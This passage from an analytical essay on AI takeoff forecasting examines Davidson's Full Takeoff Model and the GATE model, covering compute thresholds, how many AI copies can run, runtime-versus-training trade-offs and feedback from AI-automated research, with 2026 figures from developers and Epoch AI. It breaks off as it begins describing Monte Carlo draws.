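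The freelance scores look more like a jump. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, completed 17.9% of projects, and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% by 10 November. This may be partly because evaluators pass or fail each project as a whole. If a project has ten parts and the client rejects it when any part is bad, a model that gets each part right 84% of the time completes about 18% of projects. A model that gets each part right 92% of the time completes about 43%, so a modest improvement in skill can more than double the share of projects completed.

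Automation, however, depends on the finished project. A firm can't lay off its animator just because AI gets most of each video right. Davidson's 6% may be a reasonable probability for a sudden jump in underlying ability, but sudden jumps in how much of a particular kind of work AI can take over seem considerably more likely.

### What would show the mapping to be wrong

The clearest evidence against the claim that effective compute sets what AI can automate would be models with equal effective compute that could do very different shares of work. Researchers would first estimate each model's effective compute without using the tasks, for instance from its loss on ordinary text. One model might have used 10²⁷ FLOP, and another 10²⁶ FLOP with software ten times as efficient. If one could do 15% of a broad sample of tasks and the other 40%, and other pairs showed similar differences, forecasters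 would have to model FLOP and software separately.

One such pair wouldn't be enough, because efficiency varies so much between models from the same developer. GPT-5's training run used less raw compute than GPT-4.5's but may have used more effective compute, so it isn't a counterexample.

A plateau would also count against the mapping. If the gap is 4 OOMs, the straight line implies that 2 more OOMs will add 40 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can automate. If AI barely improved on a fixed and varied set of tasks over that range, while still far from completing all of them, then either the thresholds are much further apart than Davidson thinks or something other than effective compute is limiting AI.

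A rapid rise in automation without much more effective compute would be equally strong evidence against the mapping between them. The best freelance score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and no public estimate shows a training run larger than Grok 4's in that time. But software may have improved quickly, and developers may have kept larger runs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the mapping failed. Developers know how much FLOP each of their runs used, and could settle much of this by testing all their models on the same set of tasks, kept out of training.

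## Checking that enough copies can be run

The largest training run determines which tasks AI can readily perform. Whether AI can readily automate them also depends on how many copies can run:

number of copies = FLOP/s available for running AI ÷ FLOP/s one copy needs

*GATE* calls the result the number of "digital workers" and calculates it separately for each task.

### Two cases

The hardware that trained a system can run copies of it once training ends, so the training run itself gives a first estimate of the available FLOP/s. Davidson assumes that AGI takes 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP to train and that one copy needs 10¹⁶ 2020-FLOP/s. If the run lasts 10⁷ seconds, about four months, the hardware performs 10²⁹ FLOP/s and can run

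10²⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10¹³ copies

That matches Davidson's figure of about 10 trillion copies, more than 1,000 for every person alive. Having that many copies explains why he finds that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck.

If AGI takes only 10²⁸ FLOP to train and a copy still needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same steps give 10²¹ FLOP/s, enough to run only 100,000 copies. That might be enough to replace the tens of thousands of people who work on software for leading AI systems, but not the world's office workers. Davidson warns that if training AGI takes less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, developers may be unable to run enough AGIs even to speed up research much.

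The two cases differ because training takes far more computation relative to use in the first than in the second. The first run takes as much computation as one copy would use in 3 trillion years, and the second as much as one copy would in about 32,000 years. With Crox's requirement of about 10³², the training hardware could run a billion copies.

The second case is probably too pessimistic, because a system that takes less compute to train is usually a smaller model, which also takes less compute to run. If developers increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, following the Chinchilla scaling rule, the number of parameters rises with the square root of training compute. A run that uses 10⁸ times less compute then produces a model with 10⁴ times fewer parameters. Each copy needs 10¹² FLOP/s, and the hardware can run a billion of them.

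A language model's training speed gives a quick estimate of how many copies the same hardware can run, because training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating one, whatever the model's size. Hardware that trains a model on 10¹³ tokens in 10⁷ seconds can generate about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. The forum post *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 copies for GPT-4, each producing 10 words a second. Both estimates are somewhat high because chips usually have lower utilisation when they generate text.

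### Units again

Davidson's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per AGI is in 2020-FLOP, so dividing today's physical FLOP/s by it gives far too few copies. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At full speed they perform 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, and dividing that by 10¹⁶ gives 1.5 million AGIs. If software efficiency has tripled each year for five years, and running AI has benefited as much as training it, the same chips could run about 360 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 170,000 AGIs before this software adjustment and 41 million after it.

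*GATE* assumes that the compute needed to run one copy depends on the task. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, a figure based on early software for reading printed characters, which used about a million FLOP per character and read 20 characters a second. The hardest tasks need 10²⁴ FLOP a year. That figure starts from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then adds one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is unusually efficient. *GATE* puts the world's runtime compute at 10²⁸ FLOP a year at the start of 2025.

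| Task | FLOP per worker per year | Digital workers if all runtime compute went to this task |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10¹⁵ | 10 trillion |
| Halfway | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 300 million |
| Hardest | 10²⁴ | 10,000 |

With the same tripling of software efficiency, *GATE*'s hardest tasks need nearly 800 times as much compute per worker as Davidson's AGI. The two figures look similar because *GATE*'s 10²⁴ FLOP a year is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but *GATE* counts in 2025-FLOP. A shortage of copies still isn't inevitable in *GATE*, because its training requirement for full automation is also very high. Hardware that could finish a training run of 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP in a year could run 3 trillion workers on the hardest tasks.

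### How many agents the chips can run

A chip's FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many copies of a model it can run. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task using tools, has to keep a long record of its work in memory and read from it constantly. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore rates chips by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. In the test workload, each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

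Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its peak 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. One GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, but iXBT reports that the next generation should raise this only about 2.2-fold, so the 4.6-fold growth is unlikely to continue. The index also measures potential capacity, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

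In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run at once. High-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they converted projected memory shipments into GB300-equivalents and multiplied by the number of agents each could serve. The result is 33 to 171 million agents with frontier models, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.9 billion with the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro.

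An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This range assumes that all the chips run agents. If only a fifth of them did, it would be 28 to 140 million, and delays in building data centres would reduce it further.

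How many workers AI agents can replace depends on what the agents can do and how fast they work, as well as how many hours they run. An agent that can't do a task replaces no one at it, however long it runs, and one that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. In total output, that equals 50 million copies at human speed.

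Supply could still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that if current trends continue, a shortage is near, especially for agents that must keep long records in memory. It expects frontier models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Li and Bye look further ahead and consider a glut possible. If a fifth of the compute earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but even fivefold annual growth would take leading developers' revenue to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Since either outcome is plausible, a forecast for 2027 shouldn't assume that copies will be abundant.

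### Thinking for longer instead of training for longer

A developer with more computing power than it needs for copies can let each copy think for longer. *GATE* represents the benefit as

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (runtime multiplier)^(1/m)

The slope m is the number of OOMs of runtime compute that replace one OOM of training. With a slope of 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the usual runtime compute performs like one trained with 10³¹:

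10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹

The default slope is 2, with a range of 1 to 4. The default cap on the multiplier is 10⁵, with a range of 10³ to 10⁷. Four of the default cap's five orders of magnitude come from longer thinking, and one comes from undoing "overtraining", in which developers train a small model for longer than is efficient so that it's cheaper to run.

The planner in *GATE* uses extra runtime compute only on tasks that need it. If a task requires a larger training run than any done so far, its runtime compute is multiplied by the ratio of the required training compute to that of the largest run, raised to the power m. When the slope m is 2, a model trained with a tenth of the required compute needs 100 times as much runtime compute for that task, and one trained with a hundredth needs 10,000 times as much.

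Davidson thinks this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. As the earlier calculation shows, each OOM removed from the run leaves a tenth of the training hardware and raises the compute each copy needs by m OOMs, so the number of copies falls by 1 + m OOMs. The table assumes 10⁷ seconds of training and a baseline of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy.

| Training run | Copies, slope of 1 | Copies, slope of 2 |
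|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁵ | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10³⁴ | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10³³ | 10 million | Beyond *GATE*'s default limit |

If full automation takes a billion copies, the trade saves 2 orders of magnitude of training compute at a slope of 1, and 1.3 at a slope of 2. Davidson's illustration uses a slope of 1, with a 10³⁴ FLOP run doing the work of a billion full AGIs. Including the trade in the Full Takeoff Model makes his best-guess date about five years earlier. The saving depends on having trillions of copies to give up, so someone who expects AGI to need only 10²⁸ FLOP should expect a much smaller saving.

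The early evidence was encouraging but narrow. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to maths problems and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. That works when a program or another model can recognise a good answer, which is harder for tasks like writing a business plan.

### What reasoning models have shown

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have made this trade a normal part of using AI. They have also led to a dispute about whether progress now depends on spending ever more on runtime compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes and responds to the argument of Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute.

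Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time the model is used. He also thinks that reinforcement learning on its own yields little improvement for the compute it takes. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more runtime compute raised the score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from runtime compute.

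Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes solve, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however long they thought, so a developer can't simply replace it with runtime compute.

The 10,000-fold figure is weak evidence because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and there are few data points. The rounded scores imply a factor nearer 4,000. Later models are broadly consistent with Ord's estimate, but better methods could change it. Epoch AI cites an experiment at much smaller scales in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as another for each tenfold increase in compute.

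Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper chips.

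At those rates, a task that costs 100 times too much when AI first manages it becomes affordable in two to three years. The high cost therefore delays automation but need not prevent it permanently. The trend may overstate how quickly prices fall for real work, because distilled models do particularly well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress at the top came from using more expensive models.

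AI bills can rise without AI becoming more expensive relative to people. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks. If a model goes from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and its cost per task rises tenfold, its cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that on tasks of the length where frontier models succeed half the time, the models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved.

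That is the most relevant evidence in the dispute, because automation depends on AI's cost compared with a worker's. It supports Epoch AI's position for the tasks measured. Tasks that a model can barely do could cost far more, because the model needs many attempts or someone has to check every result.

### When the largest run is a weaker guide

The more ability users can buy at runtime, the less well the size of the largest training run predicts what AI can do. If the share of tasks AI can do rises in a straight line from 20% at 10³² to 100% at 10³⁶, a run of 10³³ corresponds to 40%. With *GATE*'s default limit on extra thinking, the same run performs like one of 10³⁵·⁵ and reaches 90%. But at that limit each copy needs 100,000 times the usual runtime compute. Hardware that could otherwise run 10 billion copies could run only 100,000 on the hardest of those tasks, and few employers would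 pay for those copies.

A forecast should therefore give the share of tasks AI can do at a stated runtime cost, such as the wage of the person the AI would replace. The threshold should be set at the same runtime cost. A forecaster who sets it by watching models that think for hours shouldn't also apply *GATE*'s multiplier, because the threshold already includes the benefit of runtime compute.

If AI costs 3% of a person's wage, an employer could pay for 33 times as much thinking before the AI cost as much as the person. With a slope of 2, that has the same effect as making the training run 5.7 times as large, which adds about 15 percentage points on the straight line. One employer could easily buy that much thinking, but if every employer did, running frontier models on the chips that Li and Bye expect by the end of 2027 would supply the hours of only 4 to 21 million full-time workers, instead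 of 140 to 700 million.

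## Feeding automation back into software, hardware and spending

In the calculations so far, the three factors grew at rates the forecaster chose. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI raises those rates as it takes over work from software researchers, chip designers and the rest of the workforce. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of this work, which further speeds up its growth.

### One step of the simulation

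The model moves forward in short steps of time and repeats the same calculation in each one:

1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Use the thresholds to find the share of tasks AI can perform, and check that there is enough runtime compute to automate them.
3. Divide people, equipment and AI systems between software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. AI does the tasks it can do, and people concentrate on the others.
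4. Raise software efficiency and FLOP per dollar according to how much research this produced, and raise world output according to how much production it allowed.
5. Set the budget for the next training run as a share of the new, larger output, and start again.

AI and human investment multiply each other's effects. If companies double the human effort in hardware research and AI doubles what that effort achieves, total research input quadruples.

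In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, population and general productivity grow at fixed rates outside the feedback loop. AI therefore speeds up research on software and chips in the simulation, but not on medicines or batteries, so its effect on world output is smaller than it could be.

### "Wake-up" at 6% of tasks

Davidson assumes wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. On his figures for world output and wages, that much work is worth about $3 trillion a year. Before wake-up, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4% a year, and the number of people in software research grows by about 20%. Afterwards, these rates rise to 17% and 25%. The largest training run's share of the world's chips starts to grow rapidly, and AI systems that do software research soon get up to about 20% of the world's compute.

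The 17% is based on past growth in chip research and in American defence and space research after the Second World War. The 6% is a guess. Davidson calls his investment assumptions "hacky" because the model doesn't represent anyone's reasons for investing.

Capital spending by the largest technology companies grew much faster in 2026 than the 22% he expected after wake-up, even though AI companies' revenue was still far below $3 trillion. Anyone who runs the model with current data should probably put the wake-up in the past, whatever share of tasks AI can do now.

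### How much progress research buys

*GATE* uses the same growth law for software and hardware. For software it is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

- S is software efficiency.
- I is the amount spent on software research in a year.
- θ (theta) sets how productive research is overall.
- φ (phi) sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. A negative φ would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.
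- λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress becomes when spending rises. If λ is 1, doubling the spending doubles the growth rate. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

The hardware version replaces S with H, the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and has its own values of θ, φ and λ. Both growth rates also shrink as efficiency approaches its ceiling.

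For example, suppose φ is 0.8 and λ is 1. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same research budget produces 16% of the growth it used to, because 10^(−0.8) is 0.16. Keeping growth constant would take 6.3 times as much research.

Over the long run, efficiency grows λ ÷ φ times as fast as research spending. Davidson estimates this ratio directly from historical data by counting how many times efficiency doubled each time cumulative research spending doubled. He gets about 5 for FLOP per dollar and 1.25 for software. If λ is 1, these correspond to a φ of 0.2 for hardware and 0.8 for software.

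Cumulative spending responds slowly when annual spending speeds up. Davidson starts with cumulative hardware research spending growing at 5% a year. When annual spending starts growing at 17%, cumulative growth takes about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar would eventually grow at 5 × 17% = 85% a year, but most of that increase comes too late to matter much in a short takeoff.

The software figure is the less certain of the two. It combines Davidson's cautious estimate of software progress, a doubling every two and a half years, with what he calls a shaky estimate of research spending. Software has improved much faster than that in recent years, but research effort has grown much faster too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

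In the Full Takeoff Model, AI does some of the research tasks. *GATE* instead measures research input only by the money spent, without separating human from AI labour. Automation therefore speeds up research in *GATE* mainly by making the economy richer and giving the planner a reason to invest more. A user who thinks human researchers will remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

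Suppose a research project has 100 equally important tasks and 100 people, with one person on each task. If AI takes over 50 of the tasks, the project can put two people on each of the others. As long as output on the AI's tasks also at least doubles, the project gets twice as much done. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x).

AI can also do far more of its 50 tasks than people ever did. It might write a thousand times as much code, for instance. How much this helps depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of whatever people still do, such as choosing which experiment to run. The Full Takeoff Model represents this with a substitution parameter, ρ (rho). With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, output rises by a factor of

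1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |
| 90% | 10× | 1,000× |

The right-hand column depends heavily on ρ, and Davidson says he has only weakly relevant evidence for its value. If ρ is −1, automating half the tasks raises output at most fourfold; if ρ is −0.25, at most 32-fold. Tadepalli uses the same formula in different notation. His central assumption about substitution makes the exponent about 2.6, so automating half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold.

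The formula gives an infinite gain when AI does everything, so the Full Takeoff Model reserves a fixed share of the work for equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with today's equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the chips that run experiments serve as this equipment.

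### A worked step

When the largest run has reached 10³³·⁵ 2020-FLOP, AI can do half of all tasks on the straight line with a 4-OOM gap. This example assumes that AI can also do half of research tasks, that this produces only the smallest gain, a doubling, and that the largest run's share of the world's chips has stopped rising. World output grows at 7% instead of 3%, which adds 4 percentage points to the growth in spending.

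| | Growth without AI | Growth with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 25% × 1.25 = 31% | 50% × 1.25 = 63% |
| FLOP per dollar | 5% × 5 = 25% | 10% × 5 = 50% |
| Spending on the largest run | 22% | 26% |
| Effective compute | 78%, or 0.34 OOMs a year | 139%, or 0.60 OOMs a year |

In a step of a tenth of a year, effective compute grows by 0.06 OOMs, and the share of tasks AI can do rises from 50% to 51.2%. The next step uses 51.2%, so research goes slightly faster.

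The gain fades if automation stops. Suppose AI never automated more than half of the tasks. The doubled research effort would quickly add to the total of past research, and each further doubling of that total would take more work. Software growth would drop from 63% to about 51% after one year and eventually return to 31%. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI continues to take over more of the research or supply more labour for the tasks it already does.

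### From twelve years to five

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff in the Full Takeoff Model lasts about 12 years without automation and about 5 with it.

A simple calculation gives almost the same answer. If AI speeds up progress by the smallest gain, 1 ÷ (1 − x), each percentage point of automation takes a fraction 1 − x of the time it would have taken without AI. That fraction falls from 0.8 at the start of takeoff to zero at the end. It averages 0.4, so takeoff lasts 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 years. The agreement suggests that the result comes mostly from people moving to the remaining tasks and doesn't require a huge surplus of AI labour.

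Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Davidson also ran the model thousands of times with varied inputs, and the median doubling times were as follows.

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
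| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

The first half of this period would show little sign of the feedback in software or hardware, so the model is hard to check before the dates of its most dramatic predictions.

The figures for the simulation's final year or two are the least believable. Davidson says world output grows too fast in that period because the model leaves out deployment delays. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of his work, argues that the omission matters for research too, because software can't double every few weeks if laboratories need several months to reorganise around each new system. Growth without limit therefore requires the delay to shrink towards zero. Davidson expects delays inside AI laboratories to be short, which is plausible, but the simulation assumes there are none.

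The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking whether it predicts the following ten years. This test would be imperfect because Davidson chose some of the inputs by looking at those years. It would also provide little evidence about feedback from AI, because AI could do hardly any research at the time.

### Could software keep accelerating on its own?

The fastest possible feedback comes from software alone, because better algorithms can run on existing chips. Suppose AI can do all software research and the world's stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run.

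Progress speeds up without any new chips or people if doubling research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, and slows if it yields less. With Davidson's return of 1.25 and no duplication of work, each doubling of software takes 13% less time than the one before. In the model, an infinite number of doublings would then take less than eight times as long as the first one, though in reality software would reach some limit before that. With a return of 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last.

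In his 2023 report, Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating after AGI until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude. He expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. He also noted that progress might not keep accelerating, because good ideas could have become much harder to find by then and researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments or training runs that last months.

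Davidson has since worked on the question with colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Davidson consider a point when AI has fully automated AI research, and ask whether the return to software research would be high enough for software progress to keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites their paper among studies whose historical estimates imply that progress would not keep accelerating if AI did none of the research. The case for acceleration therefore depends on better software supplying more and better researchers.

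### Whether experiments hold back research

The main objection is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a thousand times as many AI researchers share the same chips for experiments, most of them may spend their time waiting.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, labour and compute are good substitutes, but if they kept the ratio steady, research needs both in fixed proportions.

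Whether a shortage of compute or labour stops progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. At an elasticity of 2.58, their first estimate, halving the price of compute relative to labour makes a company use six times as much compute per employee. At any value above 1, progress can continue despite a shortage of one input, as long as the other keeps growing. Software could then keep accelerating by itself if the returns to research were high enough.

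Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so a laboratory with ten times as many chips and models ten times as large can run no more experiments than before. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make the experiments and the final models more efficient by the same factor. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

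The second estimate is weak as a measurement. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The ratio probably did change. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final runs, and earlier estimates for individual models were much lower.

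The first estimate depends on the same assumption and doesn't settle the dispute either. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of training runs to the first model completely changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if that model is right.

Even with a bottleneck, research could temporarily speed up a lot. Suppose labour and experiments each count for half of research, and the substitution parameter is Davidson's −0.5. Unlimited AI labour with no extra compute would then make research four times as fast. Progress would later slow as ideas became harder to find, but a developer could still make several years of normal progress in one or two.

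### More researchers and better researchers

Some research problems are too hard for any number of weak researchers. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Many models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Radford, which isn't believable.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a fixed amount of compute produces on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone lets AI do more of the same work while people fall behind on the rest, and improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks. For example, a laboratory with 100 people and enough chips for AI labour equal to another 100 has the equivalent of at most 200 researchers. Once AI can do half of the tasks, learning to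 do more of them adds nothing until the chips can run more AI labour.

Software can sustain an acceleration only if the returns for capability and efficiency are both above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on the growth in the length of tasks that AI completes. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration continues in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them.

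The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined. Acceleration never continues in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it continues in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and so ignores the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The 49% is therefore not an overall probability. Accounting for that bottleneck would lower it, and assuming that efficiency has grown faster than Tadepalli's 2.5 times a year would raise it.

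### How strong the feedback was in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Cunningham and eight other economists, tries to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. The paper multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. The paper sets the return to research at 1, as described above. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates that each e-fold (2.7-fold) gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to increase Anthropic's research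 effort by at least that much.

Recent progress seems to have fallen short of that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product is about 0.6. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and total research output rises less than staff productivity because labour is only one of its inputs.

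The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If software efficiency grew 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 1.6 and the requirement would fall to 9.4% per point. With 10-fold growth, Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, the requirement would fall to 7.3%, and the feedback would already be strong enough on the survey's figure. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. That suggests research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return.

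The effect of each point on research also seems to be rising. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models could be adding more. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also describes how an acceleration could start and then stop. If training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if AI cut that process's compute to almost nothing. AI may also improve much more at tasks with quick, automatic tests, such as making code run faster, than at other work in the economy. Software efficiency would then grow rapidly while the share of tasks AI can do rose slowly. A model with a single scale of effective compute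 can't represent this.

The feedback could also be stronger than a software-only calculation implies. The paper draws on work from 2026 by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, which adds loops that run through the economy. Revenue from better AI pays for chips and data, which are then used to improve AI further. Under the paper's assumptions, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.6 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The economic loops are slower because they require building chips.

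*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when companies share their advances, feedback can be self-sustaining across the industry even if it isn't within any single company. In its model, feedback can also become self-sustaining before progress visibly speeds up, and very rapid progress can happen without self-sustaining feedback. A year of rapid progress is therefore not enough to show that AI is driving its own improvement.

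### What developers measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does most of the work under human supervision. OpenAI has charted how much its researchers spend on coding agents. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced the graph, guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra.

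| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 1×, 2024 | About 8×, second quarter of 2026 |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat Anthropic's researchers | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | Near $0, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |

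All four have risen quickly, but none measures how fast AI is improving. Anthropic reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is compatible with the table. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If Claude had fully automated 26% of research tasks, Davidson's formula would give a gain of between 1.35 and 2.5 times. The true gain is probably near or below the lower end of that range, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

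Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work for the index, so a change in how the models rate it could look like a change in who leads. Claude's share also depends on how Anthropic divides research into pieces and weights them. If the index counted every piece equally, splitting one large programming job into ten small ones could raise that share.

More code may mean longer code, or code for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Spending on agents doesn't measure what the agents achieved. At an expert's rate of $150 an hour, $600 buys four hours of work, so OpenAI's median researcher was spending as much on agents as a half-time assistant would cost.

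Researchers can ask people directly how much AI raises their productivity, but people are poor judges of this. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain when surveyed, while technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups use different tools and do different work, but neither survey had a comparison group working without AI.

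METR has also tested AI research from the outside, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. That record already included years' worth of good ideas, which made further progress especially hard, so agents may well do better on newer problems that fewer people have worked on.

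## Running the model with uncertain inputs and current figures

Most inputs to the Full Takeoff Model are guesses, and a single run gives only one date. Davidson therefore ran it 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting range of dates and takeoff lengths shows how much the answer depends on the guesses.

### How the draws work

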